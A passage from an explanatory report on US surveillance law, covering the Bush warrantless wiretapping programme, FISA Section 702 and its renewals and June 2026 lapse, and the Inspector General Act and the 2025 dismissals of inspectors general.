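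Bush renewed the authorisation about every 45 days. Each renewal required an assessment of the terrorist threat, which CIA analysts at first wrote without knowing its purpose. Tenet's chief of staff then added a paragraph, originally supplied by a senior White House official, on terrorists' ability and intention to attack the United States again. Staff who later worked on the assessments called them the "scary memos" and understood that finding a threat would probably mean renewal. The renewals therefore did little to test whether the programme should continue.

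Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the first authorisation as lawful on the day he learned of the programme. OLC's first opinion directly on the programme came on 2 November, after it had begun. John Yoo, a deputy in the office, wrote the opinion without telling his superior, Jay Bybee, who was never cleared to know about the programme. Yoo argued that FISA was only a "safe harbor", an optional procedure that guaranteed legality, and that Congress could not restrict a president's warrantless searches for national security. He called FISA the "exclusive statutory means", including the word "statutory", which the negotiators had deleted in 1978.

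Yoo also argued that Congress had never clearly said it meant to limit the president in this area. He did not mention FISA's 15-day rule for declared wars, which is hard to explain unless Congress meant the act to apply in wartime. He also left out *Youngstown*, the leading case on presidents who act against the will of Congress. In 2009 OLC itself stated that Yoo's claim about Congress's silence was "not supported by convincing reasoning".

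Yoo also had a practical reason to avoid the FISA court. He was concerned that applications had to describe the "places" or "facilities" that a target used, according to a page that the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2016) re-released with fewer redactions. Officials could not easily provide those descriptions for a programme that collected communications records in bulk.

Very few people outside the executive branch knew about the programme. On 25 October 2001 the White House briefed the four leaders of the two intelligence committees, and officials gave 17 congressional briefings in all before the press revealed the programme. Hayden told the inspectors general that no member of Congress ever suggested stopping it. But Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he could not evaluate the activities without consulting staff or lawyers,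 which the secrecy rules forbade. From January 2002 until January 2006, the presiding judge was the only member of the FISA court told about the programme.

### The confrontation of March 2004

Yoo left in May 2003. His replacement on the programme, Patrick Philbin, read the opinions and became worried. Jack Goldsmith, who took over OLC that October, shared his concern. They found that Yoo had described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, so his opinions could not support those activities. The new deputy attorney general, James Comey, agreed with them, and Ashcroft did too on 4 March 2004. Hours later Ashcroft went into hospital with severe pancreatitis, leaving Comey in charge. The authorisation was due to expire on 11 March.

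On 9 March Cheney told Comey that refusing to approve the programme's renewal would put "thousands" of lives at risk. The next afternoon Cheney and other officials met the Gang of Eight without anyone from the Justice Department. Alberto Gonzales, then White House Counsel, later testified that the members agreed the programme should continue, but three of them, including Rockefeller, publicly denied this.

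That evening Gonzales and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, took the renewal to Ashcroft's bedside for him to sign. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin got there first. Comey testified that Ashcroft described his legal objections, then pointed at Comey and said that Comey was the attorney general. Gonzales and Card left after five minutes.

On 11 March Bush renewed the programme anyway, with Gonzales certifying its legality in place of the attorney general. The new text asserted that the president's power as commander in chief overrode any conflicting law, including FISA. Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters, and at about 1.30 the next morning FBI Director Robert Mueller wrote by hand that he would withdraw the FBI from the programme. Comey and Mueller spoke to Bush later that day. Comey came away thinking that Bush's staff had not fully informed the president of the dispute. On 17 March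 Bush agreed to modify some activities and stop others.

The episode shows that government lawyers can sometimes restrain a president who has decided to ignore a statute, but these lawyers' leverage came from their threat to resign. On 12 March Goldsmith had advised Comey that Bush's view of the law bound the whole executive branch, and Comey did not order the FBI to stop cooperating. Documents that emerged years later showed that the lawyers had objected to only part of the programme, chiefly the bulk collection of internet metadata. In May 2004 Goldsmith and Philbin wrote a new 108-page opinion supporting the warrantless interception of calls and emails, which continued for almost three more years.

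The New York Times revealed the interception in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request. Bush confirmed it the next day. In January 2007 the administration announced that it had moved the interception under FISA court orders, and the last presidential authorisation expired on 1 February. Congress then gave the executive broader power to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed for the part of the programme he had acknowledged.

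Hayden maintained that the programme would almost certainly have identified two of the September 2001 hijackers if it had existed earlier. The Justice Department's inspector general found that it had helped in some cases but generally played a "limited role" in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Most of its leads had no connection to terrorism.

### The two legal defences

After the disclosure, the administration's main defence was the argument from Goldsmith and Philbin's opinion. A week after the 2001 attacks, Congress had authorised the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. The administration read this as permission for the wiretaps, because armies have always intercepted enemy communications. FISA punishes only surveillance that no statute authorises, and the force authorisation is a statute. The Supreme Court had used similar reasoning in *Hamdi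 v. Rumsfeld* (2004). It found that the same authorisation allowed the military to detain an American captured on the battlefield, although another law forbade detaining citizens without an act of Congress.

This argument fits FISA's penalty clause but is hard to reconcile with the rest of the act. Congress had decided that even a declared war would suspend the warrant rule for only 15 days, so a general authorisation of force that does not mention wiretaps is unlikely to have suspended it indefinitely. Congress also amended FISA in the Patriot Act of October 2001, which would have made little sense if it had already exempted the war against al-Qaeda from the act. Gonzales weakened the argument further when he told reporters that the administration had considered asking for an amendment but that members of Congress had said one would be difficult, if not impossible, to get. In *Hamdan v.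 Rumsfeld* (2006) the Supreme Court refused to read the force authorisation as overriding statutory limits on military trials.

The second defence was that the Constitution gives the president a power to gather foreign intelligence that no statute can remove. Several appeals courts had recognised such a power before FISA. In 2002 the FISA court of review, in its first decision, assumed that the president had this power and added that FISA could not "encroach" on it. The administration could also cite Bell's 1978 statement.

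But the earlier courts were considering surveillance carried out before Congress had set any rules. Under Justice Jackson's test in *Youngstown*, a president who acts against a statute can succeed only if the Constitution leaves Congress no power over the subject. That is difficult to show for wiretaps inside the United States, because the Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces and regulate communications between states and with foreign countries. The 2002 remark was also not needed to decide its case, which concerned how the government could use FISA. A president might have a stronger claim in the first hours after an attack, but this programme ran for more than five years, and Bush could have asked Congress for new powers at any point. The Supreme Court never ruled on either defence.

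### Why the lawsuits failed

The Justice Department charged no one for the surveillance. A criminal case would have required it to prosecute people who had relied on its own written advice. Its ethics office opened an inquiry into the lawyers' conduct in 2006 but had to close it because Bush denied the investigators security clearances. The office reopened the inquiry in 2007, after a new attorney general took over.

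Private plaintiffs first had to prove standing. In August 2006 a federal judge in Detroit held that the programme was unlawful, in a suit brought by the ACLU with journalists, scholars and lawyers. An appeals court reversed the ruling by 2 to 1 in July 2007 because none of the plaintiffs could show that the NSA had intercepted their communications. They could not get that proof from the government, which invoked the state secrets privilege, a rule that lets it withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger national security.

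The Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity in Oregon, seemed to have proof of wiretapping because the Treasury Department had accidentally given its lawyers a classified document that reportedly showed surveillance of their calls. In 2007 an appeals court held that the document was a state secret and that the plaintiffs could not use it even from memory. The trial judge, Vaughn Walker, then let them rely on public evidence and ruled in their favour in 2010. He awarded two of the lawyers $20,400 each, or $100 a day for 204 days, plus about $2.5 million in legal fees. In 2012 the appeals court overturned the award. It held that FISA, which allows victims to sue a "person" who breaks the law, did not let them collect damages from the United States itself.

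Other plaintiffs sued the telephone companies, which did not have the government's sovereign immunity. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, had described equipment in a San Francisco building that copied internet traffic for the NSA. In July 2006, Judge Walker refused to dismiss a suit against AT&T, and dozens of similar cases soon came before him.

Congress ended the lawsuits against the telecommunications companies in July 2008. The new law required courts to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had received a written request stating that the president had authorised the surveillance and that officials had determined it to be lawful, whether or not it actually was. The Senate rejected an amendment to remove this immunity by 66 to 32. Supporters of immunity made a reasonable argument about fairness to the companies, which they said had acted in good faith during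 an emergency and could not defend themselves because the government would not let them reveal the requests they had received.

The 1978 act, however, already protected a company that held the attorney general's certificate. Congress had made that signature a condition of cooperation, and Gonzales told the inspectors general that the companies needed to know Ashcroft had approved. According to a 2007 Senate Intelligence Committee report, one letter to the companies, covering a period of less than 60 days, cited the White House counsel's approval instead. Retroactive immunity covered that letter too, so a company that receives a doubtful request in the future has less reason to insist on the signature the law requires.

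Walker dismissed most of the cases against the companies in 2009, an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene the next year. Opponents of immunity did get an official investigation, the inspectors general's review, which the final law ordered. The Congressional Research Service noted that the House's bill had included an audit of the programme and the Senate's had not. A suit against the government, *Jewel v. NSA*, lasted until 2022, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it after lower courts again found that the plaintiffs could not prove standing.

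## How Congress loosened and renewed surveillance law, 2007–2026

Congress temporarily legalized most of the disputed wiretapping in August 2007 through the Protect America Act, which lasted about six months. In July 2008 it passed a replacement, the FISA Amendments Act, which kept most of that wiretapping legal and ended the lawsuits against the telephone companies. The 2008 law added Section 702 to FISA, letting the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without an individual warrant. Because Congress narrowed the 1978 act, the executive branch no longer needs to argue that a president may override it for this kind of surveillance.

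### One email under two procedures

Suppose American intelligence wants to watch a supplier in Istanbul who exchanges emails with a consultant in Chicago. The 1978 procedure would require a FISA court judge to approve surveillance of that supplier individually, but Section 702 does not.

Instead, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification describing the kinds of intelligence they want to collect for up to a year. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, lists four approved subjects: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the drug trade. The certification comes with rules for choosing targets, protecting Americans' information and searching the results. The FISA court decides whether the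 certification and rules satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and reviews how well the agencies followed earlier rules.

An NSA analyst can then target the supplier. The analyst must reasonably believe that the supplier is a foreigner outside the United States and expect his account to yield intelligence on an approved subject, and must record the facts behind that judgement. The government then requires the supplier's email provider to hand over his messages. Justice Department lawyers review the analyst's decision afterwards.

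Along with the supplier's other messages, the government collects the consultant's emails to him, which officials call incidental collection. The government may not target the supplier as a pretext for reading her mail, but it may keep the emails it collects this way. If the supplier's messages are among those that go to the FBI, an agent can later search the database for her name or email address and read what she wrote to him. The agent must explain in writing why the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, and a supervisor or FBI lawyer must approve it. The agent does not need a warrant or probable cause to suspect her of anything, though wiretapping her directly would require an individual order.

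| | Individual order | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| What the court approves | Surveillance of a particular target | Subjects of intelligence and rules for collecting it |
| What the government must show | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | That its rules satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment |
| Who chooses each target | The government, with a judge's approval | NSA or FBI staff |
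| Possible targets | People in the United States; Americans abroad | Foreigners whom the government reasonably believes to be abroad |
| Targets in 2025 | 606, including 49 Americans | 349,823, none of them American |

The court does sometimes refuse government requests. In January 2025 it rejected an FBI application for an individual order because the bureau had not shown that a foreign power or its agent used each facility it wanted to monitor. In February it rejected the certification on drugs because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not explicitly say that information about an American must be necessary to foreign intelligence, not just related to it. The agencies changed the wording and the court approved it in April. The February ruling improved the rules for everyone the programme might affect, but it left agency staff to apply them to each person.

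### The searches and the case for a warrant

The FBI searched the Section 702 data for Americans 119,383 times in 2022, 57,094 times in 2023, 5,518 times in 2024 and 7,413 times in 2025, according to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used 7,724 search terms for Americans in 2025.

The FBI had often broken the rules. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a newsletter that supports a warrant rule, reports that a FISA court opinion of April 2022 counted more than 278,000 improper searches. The FBI had searched for people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The fact sheet now puts compliance at 98.9 per cent, which would mean that about 80 of the searches in 2025 broke the rules. Homeland Security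 News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) objects that nobody can independently verify this record, and that the government has deliberately disabled the programme's oversight bodies.

Officials defend the programme mainly by its results. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Officials also credit it with insight into ransomware attacks and with helping to find the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri, whom an American drone killed in 2022. According to WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, they consider a warrant for searches too cumbersome, and legally unnecessary because the government has already collected the messages lawfully. An agent may also lack probable cause early in an investigation, and would have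 none against an American victim of foreign hackers.

Most of this evidence concerns the collection of foreigners' messages, which a warrant rule for searches would not affect. Much less of it concerns how often a search for an American produces something important. The FBI cut such searches by 94 per cent in three years and officials still call the programme indispensable, so many of the earlier searches probably mattered little.

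Opponents of a warrant rule point to the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. Judges approved individual orders to surveil him despite 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications. Locke Step draws the opposite lesson, arguing that an inspector general could find those errors only because agents had sworn to a written application, while a database search leaves just a log entry. That is a good argument for requiring written reasons that someone can check later, but it less clearly supports requiring a judge's approval, especially since the FBI now has to write down its reasons for each search.

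The courts have not settled the constitutional question. In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that searching the data must be judged separately under the Fourth Amendment, even if the data was collected lawfully. A judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI's warrantless searches for an American resident's messages had violated the amendment, but allowed prosecutors to use the evidence.

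### The secret meaning of "relevant"

The bulk telephone records programme was harder to oppose than Section 702, which anyone can read, because the government kept its interpretation of the underlying law secret. That law, Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001, let the FBI ask the FISA court for business records and other "tangible things". A 2006 amendment required the government to show reasonable grounds to believe that the items sought were "relevant to an authorized investigation".

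An ordinary reader would take "relevant" records to mean records connected to a suspect. The government argued that everyone's records were relevant because it could find unknown terrorists only by searching a complete set of call records. The FISA court accepted this argument in May 2006 and ordered telephone companies to give the NSA daily records of which numbers their customers called, when and for how long, though not what they said. The government had been collecting such records without court approval since 2001. No FISA court judge wrote an opinion explaining the new reading until August 2013.

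Members of the intelligence committees knew about the programme but could not describe it in public. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. Congress renewed Section 215 the same day.

In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by 5 to 4 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. In June Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. The first one published was a FISA court order that required part of Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls. The ACLU was one of those customers, so it had the proof of surveillance that earlier plaintiffs had lacked.

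The Second Circuit ruled in the ACLU's favour on 7 May 2015. It held that records are "relevant" only if they are connected to a particular investigation, and that possible future usefulness is not enough. The government argued that Congress had approved its reading by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The judges disagreed, because Congress could not have endorsed an interpretation that the public and many of its own members did not know about. That reasoning limits how far a government can rely on Congress's silence, at least when the government has kept its legal position secret.

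The judges did not stop the programme immediately, because Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June and Congress was already debating a replacement. President Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June. The act ended bulk collection of telephone records and required more public reporting, as OpenODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Reports 2013–2024* notes. Telephone companies kept the records, and the government had to request them using a specific term, such as a telephone number. The act also let the FISA court appoint outside experts to argue against the government.

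The NSA later abandoned the smaller programme too, and in March 2020 Congress let the expanded powers in Section 215 lapse. The government had less to lose this time. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, had found no terrorism investigation in which the bulk records made a concrete difference to the outcome.

Secret interpretations of the law could still be a problem under Section 702. Since 2024 the government has had 180 days to review significant FISA court opinions for release. *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026) reports that the court issued its latest ruling on the programme on 17 March 2026 and that the deadline passed on 13 September. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff have said that the ruling concerns how analysts can read Americans' messages without a warrant. The ruling was still secret in early December,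 while Congress was debating that question.

### The renewals of 2012, 2018 and 2024

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date from the start. In December 2012 it renewed the power for five years without changes, after the Senate rejected proposals for more disclosure. Snowden's revelations came six months later, so this renewal drew very little public scrutiny of how the programme worked.

In January 2018 Congress renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act for another six years. The House first rejected, by 233 to 183, a broader reform that included a warrant requirement. The renewal required the agencies to adopt rules for searches and to record every search term used to find information about an American. It also required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of some searches, but only in criminal investigations unrelated to national security.

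When that term ran out at the end of 2023, Congress used the annual defence bill to extend it until April 2024. On 12 April an amendment that would have required a warrant for most searches for Americans failed in the House on a tied vote, 212 to 212. One more vote in favour would have put the rule in the House's bill, though the Senate would still have had to agree.

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act followed on 20 April 2024. It wrote many of the FBI's own rules on searches into law, including approval by a supervisor or lawyer. It banned most searches that look only for evidence of a crime, and required the Justice Department to audit every FBI search for an American within 180 days. These changes help explain why the FBI ran so few searches in 2024 and 2025, although it had already introduced new accountability rules in 2023, as the expiry date approached.

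The same act that tightened control over searches also widened the programme. It added the international drug trade to the definition of foreign intelligence. It also extended the duty to assist beyond communications companies to other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores messages, with exceptions such as homes, hotels and restaurants. The act renewed the programme for only two years, which gave supporters of reform an early chance to seek further changes.

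### The lapse of June 2026

As the next deadline approached, Trump called for an 18-month renewal without changes. Grayer's *FISA* (2026) reports that conservative Republicans kept insisting on reforms such as a warrant rule. In mid-April a Republican attempt at a five-year renewal failed in the House, and Congress extended the power for ten days, until 30 April, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026).

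On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191. It had no warrant requirement, but it would have required FBI lawyers to approve each search for an American and ODNI to review all such searches monthly, and it would have made knowing violations of the rules a crime. It also included an unrelated ban on a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve. Congress then extended the law again, to 12 June. On 5 June the Senate refused by 52 to 47 to take up the House's bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

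By then Trump had made an agreement much harder by choosing Bill Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had no known national security experience and had used his housing post to promote mortgage fraud investigations of Trump's perceived enemies. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 said they would not renew it while Pulte was Trump's choice, because they feared he would use its data against opponents. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said the parties had been "on the cusp" of an extension until Trump chose Pulte, according to Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, in *FISA*.

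On 11 June the House defeated a three-week extension by 218 to 198. Nearly all Democrats voted against it, as did 19 Republicans. Locke Step reports that those Republicans objected to the lack of a warrant rule. If they had voted for the extension, it would have had a majority of 217 to 199. The dispute over Pulte explains why Democratic support collapsed, but the lapse also depended on opposition from Republicans who had held out for years.

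Later that day Trump nominated Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor whom both parties found more acceptable, as permanent director. But he kept Pulte as acting director "for a short while", so Democrats let the deadline pass. The deadline may have hastened Clayton's nomination, though Trump did not say so. If it did, the sunset clause gave Congress some influence over who ran the programme as well as over its rules.

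### Why the collection continued

Section 702 lapsed at the end of 12 June 2026, but the government kept collecting communications under it. The law allows collection to continue under a certification the FISA court has already approved until that certification expires. The court had approved a one-year certification in March, so collection can continue until about 17 March 2027. Companies must still comply or risk a fine of $250,000 a day. The court has 30 days to resolve a company's challenge.

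Before the lapse, Hegseth had warned that it would be "devastating to our national security". Shutt reports in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* that Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, was more cautious, predicting that companies might sue and that collection could stop for a time. Neither fear had come true by mid-November, when Clayton, by then the director, testified that the lapse had not caused the number of communications collected to decline substantially. He still wanted a prompt renewal, in case companies began refusing to cooperate.

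The transition rule made it much safer for members to vote no. If collection had stopped overnight during a war with Iran, Congress would probably have passed another short extension, because few members would have risked the blame for an attack. But the rule also gave the government little reason to offer concessions over the summer, since it had lost almost nothing.

The sections of FISA requiring an individual court order before the government targets an American abroad also lapsed, because Congress had put the expiry date on all of Title VII, which contains them. Individual surveillance orders inside the United States come under other parts of FISA, which have no expiry date.

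### The contest over the next renewal

Congress had not renewed Section 702 by early December, and the court had not made any new certification public. The attorney general, Clayton and the CIA's director had asked Congress to act by 9 December. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, proposed attaching a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November.

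The Democrats' election victory split the party over renewing Section 702. Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted to renew it before their own party took control. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Himes, who expects to chair the House committee, predicted that "a very different 702" would come out of the new Congress. Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms and told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to achieving them.

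More than two dozen civil liberties groups urged Congress on 12 November to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill and any other must-pass bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. They asked for a warrant requirement and limits on government purchases of personal data from brokers. They argued that reform was more urgent because artificial intelligence makes it cheaper to compile and analyse Americans' data on a large scale.

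Renewing the law through the defence bill would remove much of the sunset clause's benefit to reformers, because members would have to vote on the renewal together with the rest of the military's annual legislation. Reformers have never won a general warrant rule, but the deadlines brought them a requirement to record search terms in 2018, audits and approval rules in 2024, and the House's offer of criminal penalties in 2026. If Section 702 had been permanent, reformers would have had to pass each of these as a new law, possibly over a veto.

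The deadlines have also helped the government. It got every long-term renewal it needed before 2026, won wider definitions in 2024, and could tell courts that Congress had repeatedly approved the programme. Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* argues that a renewal in December would give up the new majority's best chance to bargain for a warrant requirement. If Congress waits, the government will need a new law by mid-March to keep the programme running, because the statute authorising new certifications has expired.

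## The Inspector General Act and the dismissal of inspectors general

The Inspector General Act of 1978 put overseers inside the executive branch, unlike FISA, which depends on judges outside it. Several inspectors general later wrote the main public account of the wiretapping that bypassed FISA. More than 70 now work across the federal government. Their aim is to prevent and detect waste, fraud and abuse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). A president can dismiss most of the important ones, but Congress has twice tightened the rules for doing so.

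### What an inspector general can do

The president appoints the inspectors general of the larger agencies, with the Senate's approval. The act requires the president to choose them for their integrity and their ability in fields such as auditing, law and investigations, "without regard to political affiliation". The heads of many smaller agencies appoint their own. An inspector general works under the agency head's general supervision, but the head may not block an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. The exceptions are a few departments, including Defense and Justice, whose heads can stop an inquiry to protect national security or other sensitive matters, though Congress must receive an explanation.

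If a department is paying a contractor for work that was never done, its inspector general can obtain the department's records without a subpoena and can use a subpoena to get the contractor's. Most inspectors general cannot compel testimony from people outside the government. An inspector general who finds signs of a crime must tell the attorney general, and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The inspector general reports other findings with recommendations, which the department may accept or reject. The inspector general cannot cancel the contract, punish the officials responsible or order the department to stop paying.

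An inspector's influence therefore depends heavily on who reads the reports. Every six months the inspector sends a summary to the agency's head, who has 30 days to forward it to Congress and may add comments but not change the text. For "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, the head has only seven days. Few agency heads want to send Congress such a report, so the possibility of one gives an inspector some leverage.

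The act entitles inspectors general to see all of their agencies' records. In 2015, however, the Office of Legal Counsel advised that other laws limited the Justice Department inspector general's access to wiretap, grand jury and credit information. Congress rejected that reading the next year in a new statute, which President Obama signed.

### Farm fraud, Watergate and the 1978 act

The Agriculture Department created an inspector general in 1962, after the Texas businessman Billie Sol Estes defrauded federal farm programmes. The office existed only by the secretary's order, so a later secretary, Earl Butz, could break it up in 1974. Around the same time, a House subcommittee under L. H. Fountain of North Carolina found that the Department of Health, Education and Welfare had about ten investigators and a ten-year backlog of cases. Congress gave that department an inspector general by statute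 in 1976. Two years later, a scandal over bribes and false bills at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and supplies, strengthened the case for giving other agencies inspectors general by statute.

Watergate had made Congress less willing to trust agencies to police themselves. A federal judge who ruled on the Inspector General Act in 2025 began an account of its history with Nixon's resignation, according to Law & Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* (2025). But fraud in ordinary spending programmes was at least as important a cause of the law, which helps explain why so few members of Congress opposed it.

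In 1977 OLC, part of the Carter administration's Justice Department, objected that an official who reported to both the president and Congress would have divided loyalties, contrary to the separation of powers. It also argued that making a president explain a dismissal to Congress would interfere with his power to remove his own officers. Congress partly met the first objection by routing reports through the agency's head. It kept the duty to explain a dismissal but did not limit the grounds for one. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) records that during the debate Senator Thomas Eagleton, who had opposed the final War Powers Resolution as too weak, called independence the inspectors' "most important" characteristic. The House passed the bill by 388 to 6, and Carter signed it in October 1978.

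### Savings, and an audit that changed the FBI's rules

The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which Congress created in 2008, put the potential savings from its members' work in fiscal year 2023 at more than $90 billion, many times what their offices cost. Much of that is money agencies could save or reclaim if they followed the inspectors' recommendations, which they may never do. The totals also include fines and restitution that defendants may fail to pay, and prosecutors who worked on the same cases can claim credit for the same sums. The figures are reasonable evidence that inspectors find a lot of waste, but weaker evidence of how much money the Treasury gets back.

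They also leave out investigations whose value is not financial. National security letters let the FBI demand telephone, bank and credit records without a judge's approval. The Patriot Act made them much easier to issue. When Congress renewed the act in 2006, it ordered the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, to audit their use.

Fine's staff checked 77 case files at four field offices and found that 17 contained possible violations that agents had not reported. They also found at least 739 "exigent letters" to three telephone companies. In these letters the FBI asked for records at once and typically claimed that a subpoena would follow, although often nobody had requested one. Fine published his findings in March 2007. The FBI banned exigent letters that month and soon required its lawyers to review every national security letter before it went out.

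Fine had no power to order either change. But Congress had commissioned the audit and held hearings on it within weeks, and Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, publicly accepted responsibility. An inspector general's report is likely to matter less if the agency's leaders do not mind the criticism or congressional committees do not pursue it.

### The removal rule from 1978 to 2022

Congress tightened the rule on dismissals in 2008 and 2022.

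| Law | What the president must give Congress | Main dismissals while it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 act | Reasons, with no advance notice | Reagan, 1981: every inspector general |
| 2008 amendments | Written reasons, 30 days in advance | Obama, 2009: Gerald Walpin; Trump, 2020: Michael Atkinson and Steve Linick |
| 2022 amendments | Detailed, case-specific reasons, 30 days in advance | Trump, 2025: about 17 inspectors general in one night |

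On his first day in office, President Reagan removed all the inspectors general, saying he needed full confidence in the people who held the job. He treated them like any other political appointees of the previous administration. Members of both parties objected, and he reappointed some of them. When the first President Bush considered doing the same in 1989, Congress objected again and he dropped the idea. For more than three decades afterward, incoming presidents left the inspectors in place, although no change in the law required them to.

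The 2008 amendments gave Congress a month to question a dismissal before it took effect. They also preserved any "personnel action otherwise authorized by law, other than transfer or removal", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2020). A president could therefore suspend an inspector general immediately and wait for the month to pass.

In June 2009 the Obama White House told Gerald Walpin, inspector general of the agency that runs the AmeriCorps volunteer programme, to resign or face dismissal. Walpin had accused the mayor of Sacramento, an Obama supporter, of misusing the agency's grants. When Walpin refused to resign, Obama put him on leave and wrote to Congress that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in Walpin. Senators from both parties complained that this explanation was inadequate. The White House then added details, including a claim that Walpin had seemed confused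 at a board meeting. Walpin sued, but in 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the original short letter had satisfied the statute's requirement to give reasons.

Trump used the same formula in 2020 to dismiss two inspectors general. Michael Atkinson, inspector general for the intelligence agencies, had told Congress about the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Steve Linick, at the State Department, was investigating Secretary of State Mike Pompeo. In both cases Trump gave Congress notice and said he "no longer" had confidence in the official, according to the Congressional Research Service. He put both on leave immediately.

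Trump also replaced two acting inspectors general within the same two months, according to *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* (Garvey, 2021). One was Glenn Fine at the Defense Department, whose fellow inspectors general had just chosen him to lead oversight of pandemic relief spending. Losing the acting post disqualified him from that role. At the Transportation Department, Trump gave the acting job to the serving head of one of the department's agencies, making him responsible for auditing the department he worked for. A general law on vacancies permitted these replacements, and the duty to notify Congress did not clearly cover acting officials.

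In June 2021 the House passed a bill that would have let presidents dismiss inspectors general only for listed causes, such as neglect of duty. Congress left that limit out of the law it enacted in December 2022 as part of the annual defence act. The 2022 law requires a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for a dismissal. It generally bars a president from suspending an inspector general during the notice period unless he determines that the inspector general poses a threat in the workplace. It also limits acting replacements essentially to people who already work in an inspector general's office. Within 15 days of a dismissal, the acting inspector general must report to Congress on the work that was under way at the time, as the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* explains.

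Yale Journal on Regulation's *Congress's Anti-Removal Power in Action* predicted that these rules would do much to stop presidents from using leave to get around the notice period. The "anti-removal power" is Congress's ability to make a dismissal harder for a president without forbidding it. Congress wrote each requirement in response to something Obama or Trump had done, but all of them depended on the president at least following the procedure.

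### The dismissals of January 2025 and the court's ruling

On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed inspectors general by email without first notifying Congress. The identical two-sentence emails cited "changing priorities". AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports 17 dismissals, including all but two of the cabinet departments' inspectors general. The agencies then cut off the dismissed inspectors' access to offices, devices and networks.

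One of the two inspectors general Trump kept was Joseph Cuffari of the Department of Homeland Security. A committee of fellow inspectors general had found in 2024 that Cuffari had abused his authority, so it is hard to explain the dismissals as a judgement on performance.

In February Trump also dismissed Paul Martin, inspector general of the foreign aid agency USAID. The day before, Martin's office had reported that staff cuts had left the agency struggling to oversee billions of dollars in unspent aid.

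Senator Grassley and the Judiciary Committee's senior Democrat, Dick Durbin, wrote to Trump asking for the missing notice and reasons. But the Senate did not use its strongest tool, which was to refuse to confirm replacements. By June it was advancing nominees for two posts whose previous holders were suing for reinstatement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

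Eight of the dismissed inspectors, including those for Defense, State, and Health and Human Services, had sued on 12 February. They asked the court to declare that they still held their offices. Eric Soskin, the Transportation Department inspector general who was dismissed in the same round, filed a brief supporting the government, and a group of senators filed one supporting the plaintiffs.

On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had almost certainly broken the law but refused to reinstate the inspectors general. An injunction requires irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot later compensate. Reyes reasoned that reinstatement would help them little, because Trump could send Congress the required notice and dismiss them again after 30 days. "Failing to provide such notice is a statutory violation, not a structural breach", she wrote (quoted in Government Executive,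 2025). She postponed deciding whether they could recover back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on the president's removal power.

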